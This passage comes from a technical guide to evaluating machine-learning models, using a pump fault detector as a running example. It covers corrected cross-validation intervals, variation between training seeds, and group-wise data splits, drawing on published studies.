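Even so, the corrected interval is far better than the uncorrected one. Roth computed nominal 95% intervals from a single pass of 5-fold cross-validation by dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by √5 and multiplying by 1.96. Their coverage was only 55%. Using 1.96 with so few scores would lower coverage to about 88% even if the scores were independent, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. When Roth left out the division by √5, coverage rose to about 87%. The pump team's uncorrected calculation makes the same mistake worse by dividing by √50.

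### Which accuracy the interval describes

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2024) found that cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of the detectors a procedure would produce, not the accuracy of the detector the team installs. Their formal result covers only linear regression, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues warn against treating it as a general rule. The two accuracies are close for simple models whose error stabilises quickly as data accumulate, but can differ substantially for flexible models such as random forests with many input features. In Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues' experiments, each method's intervals contained the average accuracy about as often as the individual model's accuracy.

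The pump team's main practical risk is an unlucky final training run. The interval of 93.5% to 96.5% describes what the procedure tends to produce from 960 windows, and the installed detector could be somewhat worse than average. To measure that detector's performance, the team would have to score it on fresh labelled windows. A simple interval for a proportion would then be enough, because the detector would be fixed and the windows would be new.

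### What repetition is good for

Repeating cross-validation is still worthwhile, and many researchers do too little of it. Eve and colleagues cite a review of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, which reported that fewer than 14% used cross-validation. Their own experiments measure the benefit of splitting the same data many times.

In each run, they drew a small study set from a much larger dataset and split it at random repeatedly, holding out 20% of the records for testing each time. They also scored every trained model on a large reserved set to closely approximate its true error. The difference between the two scores is the evaluation error, and averaging over many splits reduces its variance. They then calculated how large a single split's test set would need to be to achieve the same variance. They call the ratio of that size to the actual test size the sample gain.

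In a simulated regression task with 1,000 training records, 200 splits gave a gain of about 5 for both ridge regression (a simple linear method) and an ensemble of decision trees. The gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that uses randomly generated features. On real data, including the tissue images and a set of Yelp reviews, 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11. In every setting, the gain was still rising after five splits. Many researchers stop there because five test sets of 20% add up to the size of the whole dataset.

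An approximate formula explains why models differ:

$$G \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,r}$$

Here r, the redundancy, is the share of records in the test set multiplied by the correlation between two models' losses on records that neither trained on. If every model gets the same records wrong, the correlation is 1 and r is 0.2, so the gain can't exceed 5, the same as from testing on every record once. Neural networks trained on different splits often get different records wrong, and averaging cancels part of this difference, so their gain can exceed 5. A team can calculate r after three to five splits and stop early if it is high. Across 663 simulated set-ups, r after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain.

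The pump team's figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind. At 95% accuracy, one test fold of 240 windows has a standard error of 1.4 points. A complete pass covers 1,200 windows and has a standard error of 0.63 points, ignoring the extra covariance from shared training data. The variance is then 0.40 (0.63 squared), of which split noise accounts for 0.09 (0.3 squared). Ten repeats cut the split noise to 0.009 and the standard error to 0.56 points. Compared with a single test fold, the variance falls by a factor of 5 after one pass and 6.3 after ten, so ten repeats are about as precise as a single test set of 1,500 windows. Most of the reduction came from the first pass, and the other nine required training 45 more networks.

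Repetition can also expose occasional training failures. With 3,000 Yelp reviews for training, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat a rival, BERT, on most individual splits, but it sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly, so its average was slightly lower. BERT, the better model on average, came out ahead in only 24% of runs that used a single split, compared with 56% of runs that averaged 20 splits. If a maintenance crew's detector failed to train one time in ten, testing it on a single split would probably not reveal the problem.

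A sample gain of 11 applies to only part of the uncertainty, because Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own true error before computing the variance, which leaves out differences in quality between the trained models. The baseline is a single split, so the gain over one full pass of k-fold cross-validation is smaller. Their study sets and reserved sets also came from the same source, so the gain applies to performance on P. For the pump team, it is like having more test windows from the same twelve operating conditions and none from a new condition.

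### Choosing an interval method

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interval methods at the time. They tested 13 methods on 19 sources of data, all but one simulated, using up to seven learning algorithms and datasets of 100 to 10,000 records. For most combinations they generated 500 datasets, computed an interval from each, and used 100,000 further records to check whether it contained the true error. Every method did badly on three of the sources, which had extreme outliers or strongly correlated features, so they analysed those separately.

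Five methods did well enough for closer study:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Networks to train | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected resampled t | Spread over random splits, with the Nadeau–Bengio correction | 25 | Good coverage; recommended above 100 records |
| Conservative-Z | Disagreement between separate halves of the data | 105 | Slightly better coverage, wider intervals |
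| Nested cross-validation | Disagreement between inner cross-validation and an outer fold | 625 | Recommended for up to 100 records |
| Pooled losses | Spread of the losses on individual records | 5 or 10 | Narrow, and somewhat too confident |
| Single hold-out | Spread of the losses in one test set | 1 | About 91% coverage with a 90/10 split, but wide |

Conservative-Z, also from Nadeau and Bengio, divides the data into two halves and runs a set of random splits inside each. The halves share no records, so the difference between their average scores reflects real sampling variation. The method repeats this with new halves and uses the average squared difference to estimate the variance. It tends to overestimate the variance because scores from half the data vary more than scores from all of it.

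Nested cross-validation, which Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed, sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the fold set aside. Subtracting the part of the difference due to the fold's limited size leaves a measure of how far cross-validation tends to be from the true error. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) describes the method as resampling the entire cross-validation procedure, which requires substantial computation. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by using 3 repetitions instead of 25, but coverage became noticeably worse for tuned neural networks.

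The pooled-loss interval comes from Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. It treats the 1,200 losses from one pass as if they were independent, and gives the pump team ± 1.2 points from only five trained networks. Bayle and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches 95% as the data grow, provided that the algorithm is sufficiently stable. Their proof concerns the average error of those five networks. The average error over all possible training sets is more uncertain, or sometimes less, because of the covariance from shared training data. The interval omits this covariance, which made up 45% of the first-order variance for the Brier score, a common measure, in O'Connell and Speiser's simulation. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that coverage for decision trees got worse as the number of folds increased.

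With 1,200 windows, the pump team should use the corrected resampled t interval in the form that the benchmark supports. That means at least 25 random splits, each with 1,080 windows for training and 120 for testing. At 95% accuracy, a score on 120 windows has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the standard error is

$$2.0\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{120}{1080}} = 0.78 \text{ points}$$

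and the 95% interval is about ± 1.6. This is nearly the same as the interval from ten repeats of 5-fold cross-validation, for half as many networks. A team that has already run the repeats can keep them and apply the correction. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested neural networks only on datasets of 5,000 records, so their recommendation is less certain for a network trained on 1,080.

The pooled-loss and nested methods don't work for performance measures that aren't averages over records, such as AUC-ROC. For these measures, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) propose a bootstrap in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*. It resamples the records to imitate fresh datasets and reruns the whole cross-validation on each one. To reduce computation, they run only a few splits per resampled dataset and use a statistical model to separate split noise from sampling variance. O'Connell and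 Speiser note that the method includes the uncertainty from retraining but can take thousands of model fits to give a precise estimate.

To choose between two detectors, a team needs an interval for the difference between their scores, and methods for a single score may not work for a difference. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) identifies a failure in a common procedure for computing such intervals and warns against reading much into small differences. If a second pump detector scored 95.4%, the team would have little reason to prefer it on that score alone.

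## Training with several seeds and reading the differences

The pump team's seed spread of 0.6 points came from ten networks that all used the same split of the windows. To interpret that spread, the team needs to know what the seed changed and how much of the variation comes from having only 240 test windows.

### What a new seed changes

A training program may use several random number generators. According to PyTorch's notes, Python's generator and the one in NumPy, a numerical library, need separate seeds. If the team seeds only PyTorch while NumPy shuffles the windows, the data order will change from run to run without anyone recording it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to seed every random source they can and save the seed with the results.

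A new seed also can't change anything that happened before the program started. Many developers start with a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it briefly on their own task. Changing the fine-tuning seed doesn't change the pretrained weights, so all the runs share whatever the model learned from the general dataset.

For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each model five times per task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer 93.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 90.1% when the pretraining seed also differed. A team that changed only the fine-tuning seed would therefore see about two thirds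 of the disagreement. The gap between the two agreement rates was wider on a test set built to differ from the training data.

Pretraining mattered more for gender bias. Sellam and colleagues measured how closely each model's links between pronouns and occupations followed real employment statistics. Averaged over five fine-tuning runs, this correlation had a standard deviation of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. When they regrouped the runs at random, to simulate the pretraining seed having no effect, the standard deviation was 0.05. Accuracy on the same sentences was fairly steady, at 62.6 ± 1.2%.

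### Varying one source of randomness or several

A team can give the starting weights, the training order and the data split their own seeds, then change one while holding the others fixed. Jordan (2024) did this for an image classifier in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, with separate seeds for the weights, the order and the random alteration of training images. After 4 passes through the training data, changing all three gave a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and changing only the weights gave 0.38. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158, and changing any one of the three sources produced nearly all the variation.

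Long training amplifies tiny differences. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and trained the network for 128 passes. This network and an unaltered one disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as two networks with different seeds (5.19%).

It may therefore be wrong to add the variances from separate experiments. If the pump network is equally sensitive, each new division of the windows also changes the training noise, even when the seed stays the same. Averaging five networks in each repeat would reduce that noise from 0.6 points to 0.27 (0.6/√5), which would account for most of the 0.3 points between repeats. The earlier figure of 0.67 points, obtained by adding the two variances, would then count some of the training noise twice.

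| What the team changes | What the spread describes |
|---|---|
| Training seed only | Luck in training on one fixed set of windows |
| Starting weights or training order only | Whether one source dominates, which is mainly informative for short training |
| Data split only | Effect of which windows land in the test set, mixed with training luck |
| Seed and split together | Combined noise in one reported score |
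| Every seed with every split | Each source separately, and whether some seeds do better on some splits |

The last design is called a crossed design. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses one for game-playing agents, testing every trained agent on the same maps. Its analysis separates real differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of a seed to suit particular maps, and noise from replaying the same agent on the same map. The pump team would need to train 100 networks to cross ten seeds with ten splits. If a seed were good in itself, its networks would score above average on most splits. This is unlikely given the sensitivity that Jordan found, because the same seed would lead to an unrelated network on each split.

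### Whether some seeds are really better

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but it ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Computer-vision researchers would often treat a difference of 1.8 points as a publishable improvement. Training 500 networks for longer gave 90.70 ± 0.20%, and the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy levelled off.

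Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with 50 seeds each. For each model, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across seeds, and the best and worst seeds differed by up to 0.46 points. He thinks these figures understate the variation because every run of a model started from the same pretrained weights. He acknowledges that his limited computing budget kept the CIFAR-10 networks well below the best accuracy of the time, and that better training might reduce the spread. He concludes that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others" and that luck probably inflates many published results.

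Jordan tested whether networks trained with different seeds keep their ranking on new test images. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes through the training data each. Their test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the network that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second.

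The reason is that the networks' errors on different images were almost unrelated. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Each network therefore gets some images right and others wrong by chance, and these chance differences don't quite cancel out on a finite test set.

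Jordan's formula subtracts this chance variation to estimate how much the networks' true accuracy on P varies:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(\text{error on case } i)\right)$$

Here n is the number of test cases, and each variance is taken over training runs. The true standard deviation came out at 0.033 points instead of 0.149 for CIFAR-10, and at 0.034 instead of 0.118 for ImageNet.

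The pump team can use the same formula. Suppose all ten networks get the same 9 windows wrong, and five of the ten get each of another 6 windows wrong. They average 12 errors in 240, or 5%. Only the 6 disputed windows vary between networks, each with a sample variance of 0.278, so unrelated errors would produce a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{6 \times 0.278}}{240} = 0.54 \text{ points}$$

The observed figure is 0.60, which leaves an estimated 0.27 points of real difference between the networks. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten runs.

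Jordan also shows how to predict the spread between runs from the error rate of a single run. With two classes, the variance is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. This closely matched the results for 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. The formula assumes that the networks' votes are calibrated, so that when 70% of the networks answer "faulty" for a window, about 70% of such windows are faulty. For the pump detector, it predicts a standard deviation of √(0.05/480), or 1.02 percentage points, well above the observed 0.60.

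The 9 windows that every network gets wrong explain the shortfall, because calibrated networks would rarely all agree on a wrong answer. A spread below the prediction is a reason to inspect the shared errors, which may come from wrong labels or from a shortcut like the hum.

Picard's warning about comparisons still applies despite Jordan's result. If researchers train each of two methods once and score them on the same images, the seed can shift the difference between the scores by a few tenths of a point. But Jordan's split test contradicts the idea that some seeds are inherently better than others, at least for networks trained until their accuracy levels off. Jordan notes that developers who only want a good model can in that case train it once, since retraining in search of a better one gains almost nothing.

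This also weakens the pump team's argument. If ordinary, well-trained networks have nearly equal accuracy on P whatever their seed, we should expect a small spread across seeds even from networks that will fail in the plant. Jordan found larger real differences between seeds when he tested the same ImageNet networks on shifted images.

### When the differences are real

Jordan found an exception even without a distribution shift. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but he estimated that real differences between the runs had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the variation was real.

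The spread across seeds also depends on what is measured. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, the ten networks had a spread of 29 points in certified robustness but less than a tenth of a point in accuracy. Their accuracies were similar partly by design, because the researchers stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% on the test set. They then ran a verifier on 100 handwritten digits per network, which certified 54.3% of them on average.

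Testing only 100 digits could produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. When the researchers repeated Jordan's split test, results on the two halves had a correlation of 98.6%, so networks that looked robust on one half were also robust on the other. The result was less clear for networks that detect frost in images of Mars. Their standard deviations ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points and the correlations from 31% to 83%, depending on how large an image change the verifier allowed. Each correlation was calculated from only ten networks.

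Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that differences between training seeds overturned their main results. They fine-tuned a large language model to reason in Greek and compared several datasets and training methods. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, changing only the starting values of the added weights and the data order. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the sampling error for a test of that size at ±3.4 points, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 if this is a 95% margin. The scores differed between seeds by more than any effect they had measured from a single run, so they withdrew five conclusions.

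The low-scoring run looks more like an occasional collapse than ordinary noise. It did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs, and it did much worse on logic. But all three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words.

If a model's output is random, its score varies from sample to sample even without retraining, and researchers can mistake this for variation between training runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored each resulting generator on ten sets of its images. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.438 between generators and 0.137 between sets from the same generator. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), models trained with three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics test, while resampling a language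 model's answers without retraining it typically changed its score by about 0.6 points.

Models with equal scores can also behave differently. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, each pretrained with ten seeds. Accuracy was generally consistent within a size, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had spikes in their training loss.

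### How little a few seeds establish

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself a rough estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution and K seeds give an observed standard deviation s, a 95% interval for the true one is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the χ² values are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The pump team's 0.6 points from ten seeds is compatible with anything from 0.41 to 1.10. With three seeds, the range would have been 0.31 to 3.8.

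A pass-or-fail test has a similar limit. If a share p of all seeds would fail, the chance that K seeds all pass is (1 − p)^K. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after all K seeds pass.

| Seeds | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | Highest plausible failure rate if every seed passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 63% |
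| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 14% |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.22 | 5% |

So if ten out of ten pump networks pass an acceptance test, up to 26% of seeds could still fail it.

A few runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents on eight simulated control tasks with 20 seeds each. On two of the tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three had happened to agree. Occasional collapses make this worse, since scores with rare failures aren't normally distributed. If one run in three collapses, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect of their configuration, three runs would include no collapse 30% of the time. If the rate is one in ten, ten runs would include no collapse 35% of the time.

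### How many seeds to run

The number of seeds depends on the claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly

$$K \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds for each method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points and about 100 for a gain of 2, which matches a σ of about 5 points. It warns against using the variation between test questions as σ, since that is a different quantity.

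Suppose a second pump detector scores 95.4% against the first one's 95.0%. To detect that difference, the team would need 36 seeds for each detector if σ is 0.6 points, or about 120 if σ is at the top of its interval, 1.10 points. Even then, the result would show only that the second method does better on these 240 windows.

Comparing the two methods in paired runs can reduce the number of runs needed. Detecting a difference of Δ takes about 8(s/Δ)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Pairing helps only if the paired runs share something that affects both scores. Giving two different networks the same seed number probably helps little, but applying two treatments to the same pretrained model can help a lot. Sellam and colleagues used this design to test extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns. The bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, which was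 clear evidence of an effect even though the scores of treated and untreated models overlapped.

Sellam and colleagues' method, the Multi-Bootstrap, accounts for the limited number of both seeds and test cases. It repeatedly draws new sets of seeds and test cases at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty from both sources. In a comparison of two ways of reducing bias, resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks convincing, but resampling only the test cases gave 0.053 and resampling both gave 0.132. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, calls it risky to compare models using score distributions produced by varying only the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined used seeds in this or another risky way.

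A reasonable rule is to start with ten seeds, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests for a pilot, and then decide what the claim requires:

- For an average score, ten will often be enough. The pump team's seed noise contributes 0.6/√10, or 0.19 points, to the standard error of the mean, compared with 0.73 points for the corrected standard error from cross-validation. Testing a new operating condition would be a better use of computing than an eleventh seed.
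- For a comparison, the team should put the pilot's σ into the formula, check the answer with the upper end of its interval, and drop the claim if it can't afford the runs.
- For a claim that failures are rare, the team needs about 3/p seeds without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p, or 59 for a rate of 5%.

The pilot should use as much training data as the final model. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports that the variation between runs doesn't always fall steadily as the training set grows and can rise sharply at particular sizes.

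### What the best seed's score estimates

The average over seeds estimates what the training procedure usually produces, whereas the best score tends to rise with the number of seeds tried, even if the method doesn't improve. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. The pump team could expect a best score of 95.9% after ten seeds and 96.5% after 100.

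Only part of this gain would carry over to new windows from P. The expected share is the true variance divided by the observed variance. In the pump example this is 0.27²/0.60², or about a fifth, so the best of ten would be about 0.2 points better than average on new windows, not 0.9. The same calculation with Jordan's estimates gives 5% for CIFAR-10, 7% for the smaller BERT and 86% for the larger one.

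This ratio helps settle a disagreement about whether to choose a seed. Bethard argues that developers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter, especially for pretrained language models that are sensitive to it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* calls it unsound to choose the best seed after verification. Tuning makes sense for the larger BERT, where a good seed produces a better model, but for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks it mostly selects a network that scored well on the test set by chance.

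The rule against choosing settings by their test scores also applies to seeds. In *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026), the researchers used validation data to choose one of four runs, and it had the lowest score of the four on the final test. They kept it because switching to a higher-scoring run would have meant selecting on the test data.

Researchers can also select lucky runs unintentionally. Picard points out that each time they adjust a model and run it again, chance also changes the score, and they tend to keep the version that scores best. Major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, about as many as the seeds he tried, and reviewers favour impressive scores. A paper that reports one run may therefore be reporting the best of many, with no record of how many there were.

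## Splitting the data by what will be new in deployment

Suppose the plant will run its pumps at speeds and loads that the pump team never recorded. The team can simulate this with its existing windows by training on eleven operating conditions and testing on the twelfth. Its random folds did not test this, because every network trained on windows from all twelve conditions.

### The procedure

The first step is to name what will be new when people use the model, such as a patient, a hospital, a device, a recording or an operating condition. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) state in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the validation data should differ from the training data in the same way that future clinical data will. Developers of an app that diagnoses new patients should therefore test it on people who are not in the training data. If the app learns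 from each owner's history, they can test it on later recordings from the same people.

Records often belong to groups at several levels. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, each eye scan belongs to an eye, each eye to a patient and each patient to a clinic. They advise splitting the data at the level the claim is about and keeping everything below that level together. A claim about new patients therefore requires keeping both of a patient's eyes in the same part of the data, and a claim about new clinics requires the same for all of a clinic's patients.

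The team then uses leave-one-group-out validation, which holds out each group in turn, trains on the others, and scores the model on the held-out group. For the pump detector, this means training 12 networks, each on 1,100 windows from eleven conditions, and testing each on the remaining 100 windows. Ten repeats of 5-fold cross-validation would require 50 networks. A team with hundreds of groups can save time by holding out several whole groups at once, a method known as GroupKFold.

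Let G be the number of groups, n_g the number of records in group g, and f₋g the model trained without that group. If every group counts equally, the estimated error is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(y_i, f_{-g}(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Pooling all the records instead gives large groups more weight. Both methods give the same score for the pump data because every condition has 100 windows. If one condition had 1,000, it would carry nearly half the weight in the pooled score. The team should also list the score for each group, since a good average can hide a condition where the detector fails.

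The rule about fitting and choosing only on training data now applies to whole groups, so choosing hyperparameters needs its own split by condition. Random folds would mix the eleven training conditions and favour settings that work on familiar ones. Using all the data to compute the input scaling can also inflate the measured accuracy. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with four batches of signals that they deliberately made very different. Accuracy was 82.5% when they computed the scaling from the training data only and 88.3% when they used all the data. Roth found that this mistake had almost no effect on ordinary datasets, so it probably matters mainly when the groups differ a lot.

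Keeping groups whole takes priority over stratification. If only a few groups contain faults, balanced folds may be impossible.

### How a random split lets a model recognise the group

Windows cut from one recording share a pump speed, a sensor mounting, background noise and usually a label. A network trained on most of a recording can recognise the remaining windows by their speed, mounting and noise, and give them the label it has learned without detecting the fault. Overlapping windows make this easier. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* describes a split in which consecutive windows shared all but one reading, so the training set often held near-copies of the test windows.

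Recognising a group can help even when the group contains both classes. Suppose healthy pumps vibrate at level 2 and faulty ones at level 4 when running slowly, but at levels 5 and 8 when running fast. A network trained on both speeds can learn a separate threshold for each. It has no threshold for a third speed, where it may call every pump faulty. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of bearing-fault diagnosis, does not count it as bearing-level leakage when a bearing appears in both the training and test data with different labels, because recognising the bearing doesn't reveal the answer. But the resulting score may still overstate performance on new bearings or speeds.

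Hospitals can be just as easy to recognise. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify the source of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Given the ECG and the patient's age and sex, the network chose correctly among five sources 96.9% of the time. Always choosing the largest source would have been correct 42.4% of the time. A network given only the diagnoses reached 62.5%, so most of the information about the source was in the recordings and the patients' details. A diagnostic model could use this information, though the result doesn't prove that it will.

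A random split also keeps the score steady. Each random fold of the pump data contains about 20 windows from every condition, so every fold has about the same mix of easy and hard conditions, and the differences between conditions add little to the spread of scores. The high accuracy narrows the spread further. For 240 independent windows, the standard deviation of a score is 2.9 points at 71% accuracy and 1.4 points at 95%.

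Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with constructed brain recordings from 30 people, each cut into 20 segments. Ten-fold cross-validation on the segments gives an accuracy of 97.0 ± 0.7%. Holding out one person at a time gives 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points between people and a range from 50% to 95%. In a second constructed example, with two eye images from each of 200 patients, accuracy falls from 95.0 ± 1.2% to 81.5 ± 4.4% when both of a patient's images stay on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues chose these numbers for teaching, so they don't show how large the drops are in practice.

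### A leak detector in unfamiliar flow conditions

Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims*, measured the drop on a real detector much like the pump team's. They ran air and water in a closed loop through a six-metre horizontal pipe with an inner diameter of 50.8 mm, and could open two holes in it, 1.8 mm and 3 mm wide, to make a leak. The detector had to distinguish between no leak, a leak from the smaller hole and a leak from both. It used two pressure sensors, one upstream of the holes and one downstream, each taking two readings a second.

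Three gas velocities and five liquid velocities gave 15 flow conditions. There was one 30-second recording for each combination of flow condition and leak state, 45 in all. Cutting these recordings into overlapping windows of ten readings produced 2,340 windows.

Alquennah and colleagues, from the same research programme, had reported 100% accuracy on this loop using nine of the conditions. They split the data by time, training on the first 80% and testing on the rest, so every condition appeared in both parts. Since each combination of condition and leak state had only one recording, the test windows came from recordings the model had trained on. They also gave the model the true gas and liquid velocities as inputs.

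Suleiman and colleagues rebuilt the detector, which uses one ensemble of decision trees to decide whether there is a leak and a second to decide which kind. They then changed the split and the inputs separately, training with ten seeds for each combination:

| Split | Accuracy with velocities as inputs | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| By time, all 15 conditions in training | 93.3 ± 0.7% | 88.4 ± 0.9% |
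| One condition held out at a time | 62.6 ± 0.5% | 59.1 ± 0.6% |

With both changes, accuracy fell by 34.2 points, from 93.3% to 59.1%. The new split alone lowered it by 30.7 points. Withholding the velocities reduced it by 4.9 points under the old split and 3.5 under the new one, so the two changes acted almost independently. The pattern was similar for windows of six and eight readings.

The spread did not predict this drop. It was below one point in all four combinations, and the total drop was about 49 times the original score's spread of ± 0.7. Suleiman and colleagues state that their standard deviations measure "sensitivity to random initialisation within a fixed data partition", not the uncertainty from repeating the physical experiment.

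The errors would matter to an operator. The detector raised an alarm on 34.1 ± 1.0% of leak-free windows, up from 0.0%, and missed 10.2 ± 0.4% of leaks, up from 0.1%. A monitor that scored a new window after every reading would raise about 40 false alarms a minute, though many would come from overlapping windows. Suleiman and colleagues warn against applying these laboratory rates directly to a working pipeline.

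Other models did no better. The nine classifiers tested scored between 39.4% and 61.6% on held-out conditions. Two of the nine make no random choices, so each had the same accuracy with all ten seeds, 39.4% for one and 57.9% for the other. The main detector scored exactly 33.3% with every seed in two conditions, both at the highest liquid velocity. A model gets that score if it gives the same answer for every window in a condition.

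Suleiman and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPLA-12, a public set of 684 sound recordings from a gas pipeline. The task was to identify one of three gas pressures, and the groups were four combinations of microphone and background noise. Accuracy was 96.8 ± 1.3% with a random split. It was 33.7 ± 1.1%, about what guessing would give, when they held out one group at a time and gave the model no information about the group as input. With that information, accuracy was 35.4 ± 2.5%. They describe the ±2.5 as genuine uncertainty between groups, but by their own definition it is a standard deviation over seeds. Four groups are also too few to measure uncertainty between groups well.

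The audit had only one recording per condition and leak state, so holding out a condition also held out its recordings. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from new flow conditions and how much from new recordings. A second recording of each condition would separate the two. The researchers also had to infer the missing labels for the downstream sensor in six of the 15 conditions. Accuracy was even lower on the nine labelled conditions, at 50.9 ± 0.5%, so the inferred labels don't explain the drop.

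Suleiman and colleagues cite similar results in other fields. In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, for example, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026) predicted fear of reinjury after knee surgery from repeated movement trials. Their performance score fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when they kept each participant's trials together. Random splits remain common in work similar to the pump team's. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* examined 18 papers on bearing faults published in one journal in 2025. Eight split the data at random and nine split by condition, usually the load. Earlier reviews had found splitting problems in over 90% of papers in the field.

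### Predicting performance at a new hospital

A group split gives a lower score, but that score isn't necessarily more accurate. Leinonen and colleagues tested which kind of split better predicts a model's performance at a new hospital. They combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of model to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal heart rhythm.

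They first set one source aside to stand in for the new hospital. They then estimated the AUC from the other four in two ways. Stratified 4-fold cross-validation mixed the four sources in every fold, while leave-source-out cross-validation held out one of the four at a time. Finally, they trained a model on all four sources and measured its actual AUC on the fifth. They repeated this with each of the five sources as the new hospital.

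The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over the five turns, of the estimated AUC minus the actual AUC. Each AUC is an average that gives every diagnosis equal weight. The last column gives the root mean square error, which combines the mean and standard deviation into a typical error size.

| Model | Mixed 4-fold | Leave-source-out | Typical error, mixed and leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|
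| Residual network | +0.112 ± 0.113 | −0.006 ± 0.137 | 0.159 and 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 ± 0.026 | −0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.048 and 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 ± 0.041 | +0.001 ± 0.045 | 0.062 and 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 ± 0.033 | +0.004 ± 0.026 | 0.076 and 0.026 |

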